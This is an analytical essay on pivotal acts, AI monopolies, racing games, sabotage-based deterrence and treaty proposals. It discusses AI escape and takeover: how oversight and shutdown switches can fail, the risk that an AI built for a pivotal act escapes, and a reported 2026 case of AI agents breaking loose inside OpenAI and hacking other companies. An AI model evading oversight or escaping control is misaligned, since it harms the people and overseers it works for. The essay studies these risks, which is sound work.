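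In the same example, the value of a temporary AI monopoly depends on whether it shortens the dangerous period or only postpones it. The whole future is worth about 5,100 years here. If a gamble removed all risk for the first 50 years, and the dangerous century still ended on schedule, it would add about 600 years, and a developer could accept a 10.5% chance of extinction to get it. But a regime that only freezes AI development may postpone the start of the dangerous century until the regime ends. The gamble would then add less than 50 years, and the acceptable risk would be below 1%.

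Which case is closer to the truth depends on what would end the danger. If the danger ends because researchers learn how to build safe AI, a freeze is useful as long as they keep learning during it. If the danger ends only once humanity has built safe AI and got through the transition, a freeze postpones the problem.

Muñoz Morán also allows for several dangerous periods, or "great filters", with safer ones in between. This fits AI better than a single time of perils, since a world that gets past one dangerous generation of systems may have to face another. On Muñoz Morán's default numbers, a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk today by only about a quarter. Muñoz Morán is more pessimistic about how long reductions in risk last, and suggests that actions which cut risk drastically for more than 50 years are rare, because politics and technology change and because somebody else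 might have taken the same step later anyway. This hypothesis has little data behind it, but it should worry a developer whose plan depends on a thousand years of safety.

In both models, the later risk never falls below some fixed level, which limits what permanent safety can be worth. If the risk kept falling, permanent safety would be worth far more than 999 centuries, but a short respite would still be worth only a little more than its length.

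### Can humanity know that it is safe?

In the models so far, humanity is either in danger or out of it. Some philosophers doubt that humanity can escape danger from AI so completely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"). Humanity might ban the research that would make it so powerful (a "cultural plateau"). Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do aim to destroy it ("oversight").

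Humanity needs only one of these four to work, so the chance of doom is the chance that all four fail, which is found by multiplying their failure rates. Doom here includes near-extinction and a drastic loss of human autonomy, but not an AI government that leaves people free in their private lives. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%; at 10% each, it is 66%.

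A developer that uses its AI to stop all rivals in effect imposes a cultural plateau, or ban on AI progress, on everyone else and relies on alignment or oversight for its own system. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any of these would hold over long periods. A ban has to last for thousands of years, and they know of no accident that has restrained a technology for even a thousand. Oversight depends on human supervisors and shutdown switches, any of which can fail, and small risks add up over time. Safety methods may also fall behind whenever AI gains a new ability. Even perfect control might not last, because developers who feel safe tend to build something more powerful.

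These periods when safety falls behind do less damage than the permanent relapse in the earlier calculation, as long as safety catches up again. Suppose that one century in ten, at random, carries a 20% risk and the others 0.1%. The average risk is then about 2.1% a century, and the future is worth 47 centuries, compared with 13.9 when the first relapse is permanent. But although this regime is safe nine tenths of the time, 47 centuries is less than a twentieth of the 999 that the future would be worth if the risk were always 0.1%.

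Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raised a different problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). The four-story model assumes that once humanity reaches one of the stories, AI poses no further existential risk. Vredenburgh argues that this assumption holds for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks, where somebody with control over a powerful technology causes a sudden catastrophe, but not for risks that accumulate. Moderately capable AI could spread through the economy, politics and the military, gradually weakening all of them until some ordinary shock brings them down together. A technical plateau would not prevent this, because the process needs no further progress in AI.

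Vredenburgh models such a collapse on a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The small failures that might have led to stricter rules were therefore easy to absorb until the whole system was fragile. If AI risk builds up in this way, a world that has stopped all dangerous new projects could go for a long time without any sign that its danger was still growing. She recommends something like central banks' stress tests, in which regulators check how institutions would cope with a sudden shock.

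In their responses to critics (2025), Cappelen and colleagues answer that the model already covers slow risks because it spans thousands of years. They argue that if fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over several centuries, AI would have been powerful enough to threaten humanity, and the world would never have reached a technical plateau.

That answer saves the model, but it makes survival part of what it means to reach a plateau, so nobody can tell that they have reached one just by observing that AI has stopped improving. A government that had halted AI progress worldwide would still have to find out whether the AI already running in its banks and armies was making them fragile. If that fragility left a risk of 1% a century instead of 0.1%, even a permanent halt would be worth 99 centuries rather than 999.

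### A climb to Armageddon

Partial safety might be worse than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. A decent bystander should therefore refuse to give it to her.

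Their argument about AI has the same structure. They claim that AI will at some point have a serious failure, meaning one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, so they conclude that the measures make things worse and people shouldn't adopt them.

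The argument holds even if the failure is not certain. Suppose an early accident would kill 10,000 people and frighten the world into giving up dangerous AI forever, while a late one would kill all eight billion people. If we count only deaths, a measure that prevents the early accident is worth adopting only if it also reduces the chance of the late one to less than one in 800,000.

However, this works only if the early accident ends the climb. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it is obviously right, since the other attacks will happen anyway. The philosophers accept this but reply that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might make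 them less likely.

The main question is whether people learn from smaller disasters, and the historical record is mixed. *AI Survival Stories* mentions the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents that made reactors much harder to build. It also notes that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet the world has banned neither polluting devices nor cars. AI is probably closer to cars than to airships because so many people profit from it, though a single dramatic accident would be harder to ignore than a steady toll of deaths.

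Another answer is that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think this unlikely, because safety has to hit a small target every time, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. They also expect the balance to fluctuate, and a single bad period once AI is very powerful could be fatal. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can be perfectly safe, but a weaker reason to think that failure is inevitable. If the risk in each period falls fast enough, the total risk can stay well below 100% even over unlimited time.

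Unlike chalk, some safety measures reduce the harm from a failure as well as its likelihood. The paper mentions handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. She may climb higher and still be better off. For AI, the equivalents would be measures that limit the damage when a system fails, such as keeping it away from weapons or making sure that essential services can run without it. The three philosophers grant that handles could be a great idea, but they warn that limiting the damage from a very powerful AI may be as difficult as preventing the failure.

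A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper objects that it overlooks the safety measure many worried people want, which is to halt AI development. Halting is more like talking the climber down than handing her chalk. Another commenter adds that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. If so, refusing the climber chalk would not keep her near the ground.

The argument is most worrying for a temporary monopoly that keeps making its own AI more powerful. Suppose that by the time the monopoly breaks down, AI is so dangerous that humanity goes extinct immediately instead of returning to the old 20% risk. In the earlier calculation, this lowers the value of the future only from 13.9 centuries to 9.9, which is still better than the 4 centuries from waiting if the danger never ends. But if humanity has a 10% chance of finding a way out in each century it survives,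 waiting is worth 288 centuries, and this monopoly would be far worse than waiting even if launching it carried no risk.

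## What happens when a pivotal act fails?

A bid to stop all rival AI projects can also fail outright, without achieving even a temporary monopoly. People discussing pivotal acts can easily overlook this, because a pivotal act succeeds by definition.

### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, developed the idea of a pivotal act. He worried that even if the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as humans at most things, were safe, other developers would soon build their own, and one of them might be careless. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first developer therefore has to use its AGI to stop the others. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. He has said that he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

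According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the term appeared on Arbital in 2015 but caught on only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Arbital defines pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". At first, "pivotal" also covered equally important disasters. But researchers kept finding that they had no clear way to talk about the good events alone, so by late 2021 they used the word only for those.

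Arbital warns against stretching the definition of a pivotal act. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher might prefer to study truck drivers who lose their jobs to automation, because that paper is much easier to finish. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at preventing an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper would be one tiny influence among many. Arbital contrasts this with an AI that copies fifty researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster. They would do 27 years of AI safety work every day, which nobody could have done otherwise.

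The LessWrong post criticizes people for stretching the term anyway to include anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that a delay can count if somebody has a plan for using it, so a six-year delay is enough for a plan that needs six years.

The narrow definition helps people choose research topics, but it is awkward for a developer making plans, because a developer can only decide to attempt a pivotal act, not to succeed at one. Someone can therefore consistently believe that humanity needs a pivotal act and that no existing developer should attempt one. Yudkowsky doesn't expect attempts to go well. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that humanity was not on course to get one. Accepting those odds makes sense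 only if he thinks humanity's prospects are very poor without such an AGI.

### Four ways to fail

The easiest failure to overlook is a plan that is never carried out. To stop its rivals, a developer first has to get ahead of them, and if it hurries, they will probably hurry too. Suppose this lowers the baseline from 0.6 to 0.5. If the developer's directors see what the plan involves once the system is ready and refuse to go through with it, the world is worse off than if the developer had never started.

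*Winning Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, compares winning an AI race with the US nuclear monopoly after the Second World War. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow immediately. This might in theory have preserved American supremacy, but it was never going to happen. The essay concludes that the US would have been much better off not getting into that position. It also rejects the idea of winning the race and then asking the AI what to do, because the AI may have nothing to suggest except the plans its owners have already refused.

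In the running example with a 10% chance of catastrophe, going ahead with the act is worth 0.69. If preparing for it lowers the baseline to 0.5, the developer needs at least a 53% chance of going through with it for the plan to be better than never starting. Preparation can also trap the developer. If the act's value then falls to 0.55, going ahead is still better than backing out, which leaves the world at 0.5, but never starting would have been better than either.

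A developer that gets ahead and then abandons the act could use its AI for safety research instead, which might raise the baseline by more than the race lowered it. However, it could have planned to do that from the start, without alarming anybody.

If the developer does try, but nothing happens and nobody notices, the world stays roughly at the baseline. This is the harmless failure in Binder's model. The developer can then try again, but repeated attempts carry more total risk than a single one. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of working, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of doing nothing. A developer that keeps trying until something happens has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

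An act with no effect is more harmful if people believe that it worked. Some commenters on LessWrong discussed a worldwide system that would detect rogue AI and shut it down. One, who builds hardware and software systems, pointed out in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that such a system can fail without being hacked, simply by not detecting a rogue AI. Another saw no good way to design the detector. An imprecise one will either shut down ordinary computers everywhere or let rogue AI through, while a precise one will probably have to be updated as AI changes, and each update gives an attacker another way in. People who rely on a detector that doesn't work are probably worse off than people who know they have none, because those who feel safe take more risks.

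An attempt that publicly half works is probably worse still. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a developer able to enforce one limited policy worldwide, such as a restriction on powerful computers. The same power would let it dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond. A failed attempt would give the remaining projects a reason to work faster and in secret, and might lead to sabotage and retaliation between states. It would also make agreements harder to reach, since nobody would trust the developer's promises.

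A partial success might help by delaying some dangerous projects and shocking governments into regulating the rest. Much depends on which projects survive. Projects that work openly are easier to stop than those that hide, and they may also be more careful. The running example assigns 0.5 to a failed attempt. This would fit a developer that expects half of its failures to go unnoticed, leaving the world at 0.6, and the other half to provoke its rivals, leaving the world at 0.4.

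The AI used for the act may also escape control. Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because any AI that can stop everyone else from building AGI is powerful enough to be dangerous if it escapes. A developer therefore can't limit the damage by using a weak system. Most such escapes belong under catastrophe in the list of outcomes, and are far worse than the baseline.

People can sometimes contain an escape by a weaker system, and may learn from it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which reviews the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name, describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These agents weren't built for a pivotal act. MIRI later announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the incidents along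 with calls from AI executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. A contained escape could therefore leave the world better off than the baseline, if people act on the warning. But a system built to overpower all other AI projects would be unusually hard to contain.

### Harm from the intention alone

A plan for a pivotal act can do damage before anyone attempts it. This is the AI researcher Andrew Critch's main objection in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. If a company intends to destroy everyone else's AI chips, other companies will fear that it is going to do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake, and they will be desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first.

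The company will also have trouble with its own staff. It has to employ people willing to violate property laws and national borders for the greater good, so its chief executive has to wonder whether one of them will take a copy of the AI and use it against the company, also believing it serves the greater good. A commenter on Critch's post adds that if many people who work on AI safety advocate pivotal acts, the decision-makers they need to influence will stop trusting them.

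Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course, but he objects to one company, government or AI system making the whole change by itself. He proposes a "pivotal process" that many institutions carry out together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed or installed a part of it.

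He expects a process to be safer, because it changes the world one piece at a time, and easier, because it doesn't constantly alarm people. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination this requires. A process should also do less damage if it fails. If one country's part doesn't work, the others may still be useful, and countries that agreed to a change have little reason to retaliate when it goes wrong.

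### A game in which the plan causes the race

*Claim*, an EA Forum post, uses a simple game to make the fear of a race more precise. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. The present situation is worth 0 to both, and a catastrophe is worth −1. A safe AI is worth u₁ to the developer that builds it first and a smaller amount, u₂, to the other. If only one developer races, it causes a catastrophe with probability p.

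First suppose that whoever builds a safe AI immediately takes control of all other AI development, as in a pivotal act. The world then runs the risk p only once, even if both race. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect

(1 − p) × (u₁ + u₂)/2 − p

A developer that holds back while the other races can expect

(1 − p) × u₂ − p

This is always less, because u₂ is smaller than u₁. Holding back gives up the chance of winning without making the world any safer, since the other developer runs the same risk anyway. So if each developer expects the other to race, both will race, however small the winner's advantage.

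Now suppose that nobody takes control, and each developer that races runs its own risk. Both racing is then stable only if

p < (u₁ − u₂) / (u₁ + u₂ + 2)

The next table shows what a developer can expect from each combination of choices, given a 20% risk, u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.1.

| | The winner controls all AI | Each takes its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −0.04 | −0.04 |
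| It holds back while the other races | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Both race | −0.08 | −0.26 |

In both versions, the developers would do best if neither raced, and neither gains by racing alone. If each takes its own risk, a developer should hold back regardless of what it expects the other to do. But if the winner controls all AI, a developer should race once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to race. So when there is a credible plan for a pivotal act, mutual suspicion is enough to start a race that neither developer wants.

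But the table also shows why someone might want a pivotal act. If both developers are going to race anyway, the total risk is 20% if the winner takes control and 36% if not. Whether the plan helps depends on how likely the race is without it. Yudkowsky and Bensinger expect careless projects to continue whatever the careful ones do, so they think the plan does little to encourage the race and might end it. Critch thinks such plans are part of why developers race.

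*Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who want to race underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives. If each developer takes its own risk, a higher p or a smaller gap between u₁ and u₂ can be enough to stop the race. If the winner takes control, neither change is enough when each developer expects the other to race. The developers would have to reassure each other that they won't race, which is hard for a company known to be planning to shut down its rivals.

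### What follows from not trying

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's post that the AI immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. Somebody would have to control the shutdown devices and monitor every computer in the world, and some countries would refuse to be monitored. Yudkowsky asked what violence Critch would use against those countries, and how anyone could be sure that the people in charge would stay friendly. This is a fair challenge to the example, which Critch says needs much more detail. But it doesn't show that a pivotal process must use as much force as a pivotal act, because countries that join willingly don't have to be forced.

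Another commenter argues that a developer's intentions hardly matter, because an AI that shares the developer's goals will talk the developer out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals can predict this, the commenter says, so they have no reason to worry about the developer's current plans. But rivals would have to trust that the AI will be safe, and Critch argues that they fear it won't be.

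Bensinger objects, more importantly, that "safer" can mean two things. An action can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the harm that tests could cause, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Similarly, if careful developers all refuse to attempt pivotal acts, they are less likely to destroy the world themselves, but somebody else may still do it.

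In the running example, the gamble has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while waiting causes none but is as bad as a 40% chance of extinction. Bensinger is right that the developer should count what follows from waiting. By the same standard, it should also count what follows from a failed attempt, or from revealing plans for one. Even an attempt that does no direct damage can be followed by a faster and more secretive race, which supports some of Critch's worries.

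Bensinger also objects to treating people who discuss pivotal acts as villains. He argues that even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act should want people to have thought about it carefully beforehand. A last-minute plan is likely to be worse, and extra institutions and procedures could slow the most careful project just when it has the least time. This is a good argument for open discussion but a weaker one for a company to adopt such a plan, since rivals have more reason to fear a company's strategy than a forum debate.

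### Does any single act have to be pivotal?

Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He argues that safe AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can speed up alignment research, show convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and use up the "free energy", the resources and opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He admits that a global restriction on computing would be an unusual political success, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives survival. He therefore thinks a developer would have to know a great deal about politics before giving up on persuasion and trying to take control.

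The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar case by comparing AI to a nuclear power plant. Firefighters may occasionally save a plant by heroic action, but most of its safety comes from many layers of protection that stop small failures from spreading. Kulveit thinks the term "pivotal act" leads people to look for heroics and overlook small changes. Arbital, for example, describes raising the chance of a good superintelligence from 50% to 51% as highly desirable but not pivotal. In the running example, the gamble beats waiting by only 0.09, so nine such improvements would be worth as much without a 10% chance of killing everyone.

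Kulveit also asks whether anyone can name a pivotal act from the last three billion years. Bensinger finds this unconvincing, because nobody has built AGI before either. He thinks that AGI destroys the world by default, that small improvements would not add up in time, and that a good future requires some major deliberate step. Kulveit gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave a pivotal process a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if anything does.

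Their disagreement is partly about speed. Gradual improvements need time to accumulate, and a failed one does little harm only if people have time to notice and try something else. Christiano expected more of that time than Yudkowsky did, but he may have become less confident. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) reports that he now puts the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%. He defines a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI advances faster than that, the case for a decisive act is stronger, but developers also have less time to make sure their AI is safe enough to perform it.

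### From pivotal acts to an international ban

MIRI, which made the idea of a pivotal act famous, began in 2000 as an attempt to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. According to MIRI (2025), its main focus until about 2022 was technical research on how to build such AI without a catastrophe. In 2023 it turned to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI, and its 2024 communications strategy gives the objective as "Shut it Down". MIRI still wants to end the period of acute danger, but it now hopes that governments will do so together.

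MIRI's governance researchers have since rejected a plan that looks much like a pivotal act by a state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines four paths the world could take. In the first, one country builds advanced AI and takes unilateral control of AI development everywhere. In the second, countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. In the third, governments go on regulating as lightly as they do today. The researchers consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on all three, but not on the fourth, in which the world builds an "off switch" and then probably uses it for a long halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper describes the off switch as the ability to monitor and restrict AI development.

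In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft a treaty that would ban dangerous AI research and verify compliance in several ways. They believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes US senator Bernie Sanders as saying there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

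Arbital lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act. MIRI's treaty would need much of the same monitoring without creating a world government. It is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to burning GPUs. It also avoids one of the failures described above, since nobody has to win an AI race to propose a treaty.

Others take a similar position but don't ask for a complete halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China, in which companies in several countries would take perhaps a decade, instead of a year, to approach superintelligence. No company would have to disable another's systems, but each government would have to accept that its rivals will keep building more powerful AI.

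## What happens when one actor gets ahead but cannot stop its rivals?

A government that rejects a slowdown may hope to get so far ahead in AI that nobody can resist it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Anyone who wants to stop every rival AI project permanently needs something close to this. A smaller lead gives them an incomplete monopoly, which at best only partly achieves lasting AI safety.

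Being much stronger than its rivals does not guarantee that an actor can stop them. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the US was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. An industrial country could easily kill the islanders, but it can't make them do what it wants without doing things it would find morally unacceptable. The comparison is a little unfair, since outsiders have almost nothing to gain on North Sentinel and would try harder if the islanders were building a superintelligence.

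Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no losses. A government with only a decisive advantage will probably not use it if it expects to lose several cities.

### Why a large lead may fall short

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to stopping a rival. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's arsenal before the rival noticed and intervened. Countries can protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattacks by cutting them off from outside networks. An attacker might try more exotic methods, such as using tiny drones to jam missile launchers with small explosions. But Delaney expects such methods to miss some weapons,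 perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

If a rival has 500 warheads and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each one, about 25 will survive. For a 90% chance of disabling all 500, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently. That assumption may be wrong, because a single flaw in the command system could disable all the warheads at once. But no government could test such an attack in advance, so it would have to rely on its AI's prediction that the attack would work.

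The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours 2026) also concludes that deterrence will probably survive, but adds that if AI did undermine it, one state could gain unrivalled power to coerce others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes that possibility more seriously. Military technology used to advance slowly enough for states to protect their ability to strike back, but a government that automated military research might suddenly be years, decades or even centuries ahead.

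Rivals can also catch up by stealing a trained AI model, which is a file of numbers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. China would still need computers to run the model, and it has fewer than the US.

The value of a short lead depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI automates its own research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Advocates of racing often count on such an acceleration, but Mateusz replies that nobody knows what it requires or where it would stop. A rival who steals the model halfway through the acceleration also gets everything the leader has achieved up to then.

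### A lead that expires

A leader that cannot stop its rivals has to use its advantage before they catch up, and the rivals have to act before that advantage becomes decisive.

Binder's timing rule shows how strong the pressure on the leader can be. In the earlier case, the background risk was 1% a year, safety progress was 10% and the threshold was 9.1%. If there is also an even chance each year that the lead disappears, and a launch without it is worth half as much, the average value of a successful launch falls by about 25% a year and the threshold rises to 72%. Waiting to make the system safer is then almost never worthwhile. A leader with a short lead therefore has little choice except to launch now or give up the plan, which in the running example it should do if the chance of catastrophe is above 19%.

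Mateusz finds that most advocates of racing don't say what the leader would do with its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is an exception. He has proposed that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority and deny its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until its adversaries would do better to accept the same deal. This could work if China stays behind for long enough. If it doesn't, the coalition has to attack or accept losing its lead. Mateusz notes that the US did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when each was building up its nuclear forces.

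A cyberattack would be less bloody than a war, but Mateusz doubts that AI makes it easy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and much of that time went into gathering intelligence and getting the worm into the right place. China has more and better-trained engineers than Iran and would guard its AI projects closely. This argument dates from early 2025 and has weakened since. Mills reports rapid recent advances in the cybersecurity skills of unreleased models. An attacker would still need intelligence about the target, but these advances probably make the rest of the work much faster.

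A lead in AI can improve a country's defences and its position in negotiations, so Mateusz goes too far in concluding that a race is pointless if the US would never use the resulting options. But a lead is a poor basis for a plan to end all dangerous AI projects.

The rival's decision is just as unpleasant. Sabotaging the leader is worth the risk when

chance the lead becomes decisive × chance sabotage prevents this × harm of domination > chance of causing a war × harm of war

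If the rival thinks domination would be half as bad as the war, and the two chances on the left are 40% and 50%, it should accept up to a 10% chance of war. If it waited, it would learn more about whether the lead will become decisive. But the leader would grow stronger in the meantime, making sabotage less likely to work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect states to disable any rival project that bids for dominance, so no state would dare to race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

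Delaney lists the possible attacks in order of severity. They begin with hacking a data centre or secretly paying criminals to cut its cables. Assassinations of researchers and missile strikes are more extreme, and the list ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the US. He then splits the argument into claims about China and the US, with the US in the lead, and gives his credence in each:

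| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays US AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Delaney's 70% estimate is about what China will believe. He lists the strength of nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that China will hold this belief, since a country that trusts its missiles has less to fear. He gives no probability that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence.

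Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progress is gradual, so a leader can add a few computers each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to strike. It may hide its data centres or put them underground, and even a rival that can see them may not know how dangerous the AI inside is. Sabotage might fail, and the leader can rebuild. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either, because the US declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

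A defender of the proposal replies in the comments that states can agree on red lines. One red line might be using thousands of AIs to fully automate AI research, which would probably take months to produce results and would be hard to hide. Another reply counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Delaney adds that vague threats can also deter. No one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

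These replies make MAIM more plausible as a way to slow a race than to stop it for decades. MAIM also requires strange policies. Delaney suggests that a country that wants it to work should build its data centres in remote places, where rivals can attack them without killing many people, and should not pursue the highest level of computer security. A developer preparing a bid for complete control would do the opposite, and its rivals could see the new fences and bunkers as a warning.

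To judge whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares a nuclear war set off by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that nobody stops. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter to ruin the long-term future may not. Sabotage makes a bid for control more likely to fail. That failure could be better than the baseline if it ends in a negotiated slowdown, but it would be far worse if it ends in a war.

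### The suicide region

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe may have no effect on how careful the two sides are.

In Tan's model, two players compete to launch an AGI. Launching costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and creates a prize V, of which the player who did not launch gets a share S. Otherwise it ruins both players, at a cost D to each. Safety research raises π over time. The two payoffs at launch are

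leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. A player who compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, and prefers to lead as soon as

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Launching is worthwhile in itself, compared with a world where nobody launches, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In it, each player launches to avoid coming second, although it expects to lose by launching. The table gives an example in which the launch costs 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and the winner takes everything. The last column sums the two players' payoffs.

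| Cost of ruin to each player | Players launch when the prize exceeds | Launching benefits the leader above | Launching benefits the two together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251 | 501 |

Making ruin ten times as bad doesn't delay the launch at all, and it makes the suicide region about ten times as wide. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds its fire is safe as long as the other side does too, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

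But the result depends on assuming that someone will launch anyway. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players first decide whether to race, and a high enough risk makes mutual restraint stable.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and ruin is worth −100. Launching is then worth −13, following is worth −20, and if nobody launches, both players get 0. A player who thinks it can forestall its rival by going first should do so only if it is more than 65% sure that the rival would otherwise launch. If ruin is worth −1,000, it has to be 96.5% sure. A larger catastrophe is therefore a stronger deterrent to a player who has some hope that its rival will wait. Tan's cancellation is exact only for a player who is certain its rival will launch. As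 in the earlier game between two developers, a player's suspicion of its rival can be enough to start the race.

Unequal safety makes the race worse. If a player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the benefit of going first, equal to the loss from ruin times the difference in the chance of alignment. With a loss of 100 and chances of 80% and 70%, the premium is 10, enough to justify a launch even if the prize is worthless. Those who worry most about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry if they also think they are the most careful, which both sides can easily believe about themselves.

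Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but a leader with an incomplete monopoly cannot. Even if the follower keeps 30% of the prize, the players in the example with a cost of 100 still launch once the prize reaches about 3, although launching benefits the leader only above 37.5. The two thresholds meet only when the follower's share reaches about 49%. A fine for unsafe launches would also work, but to align both players' interests it would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which nobody can pay, and smaller fines, like smaller shares, help only a little.

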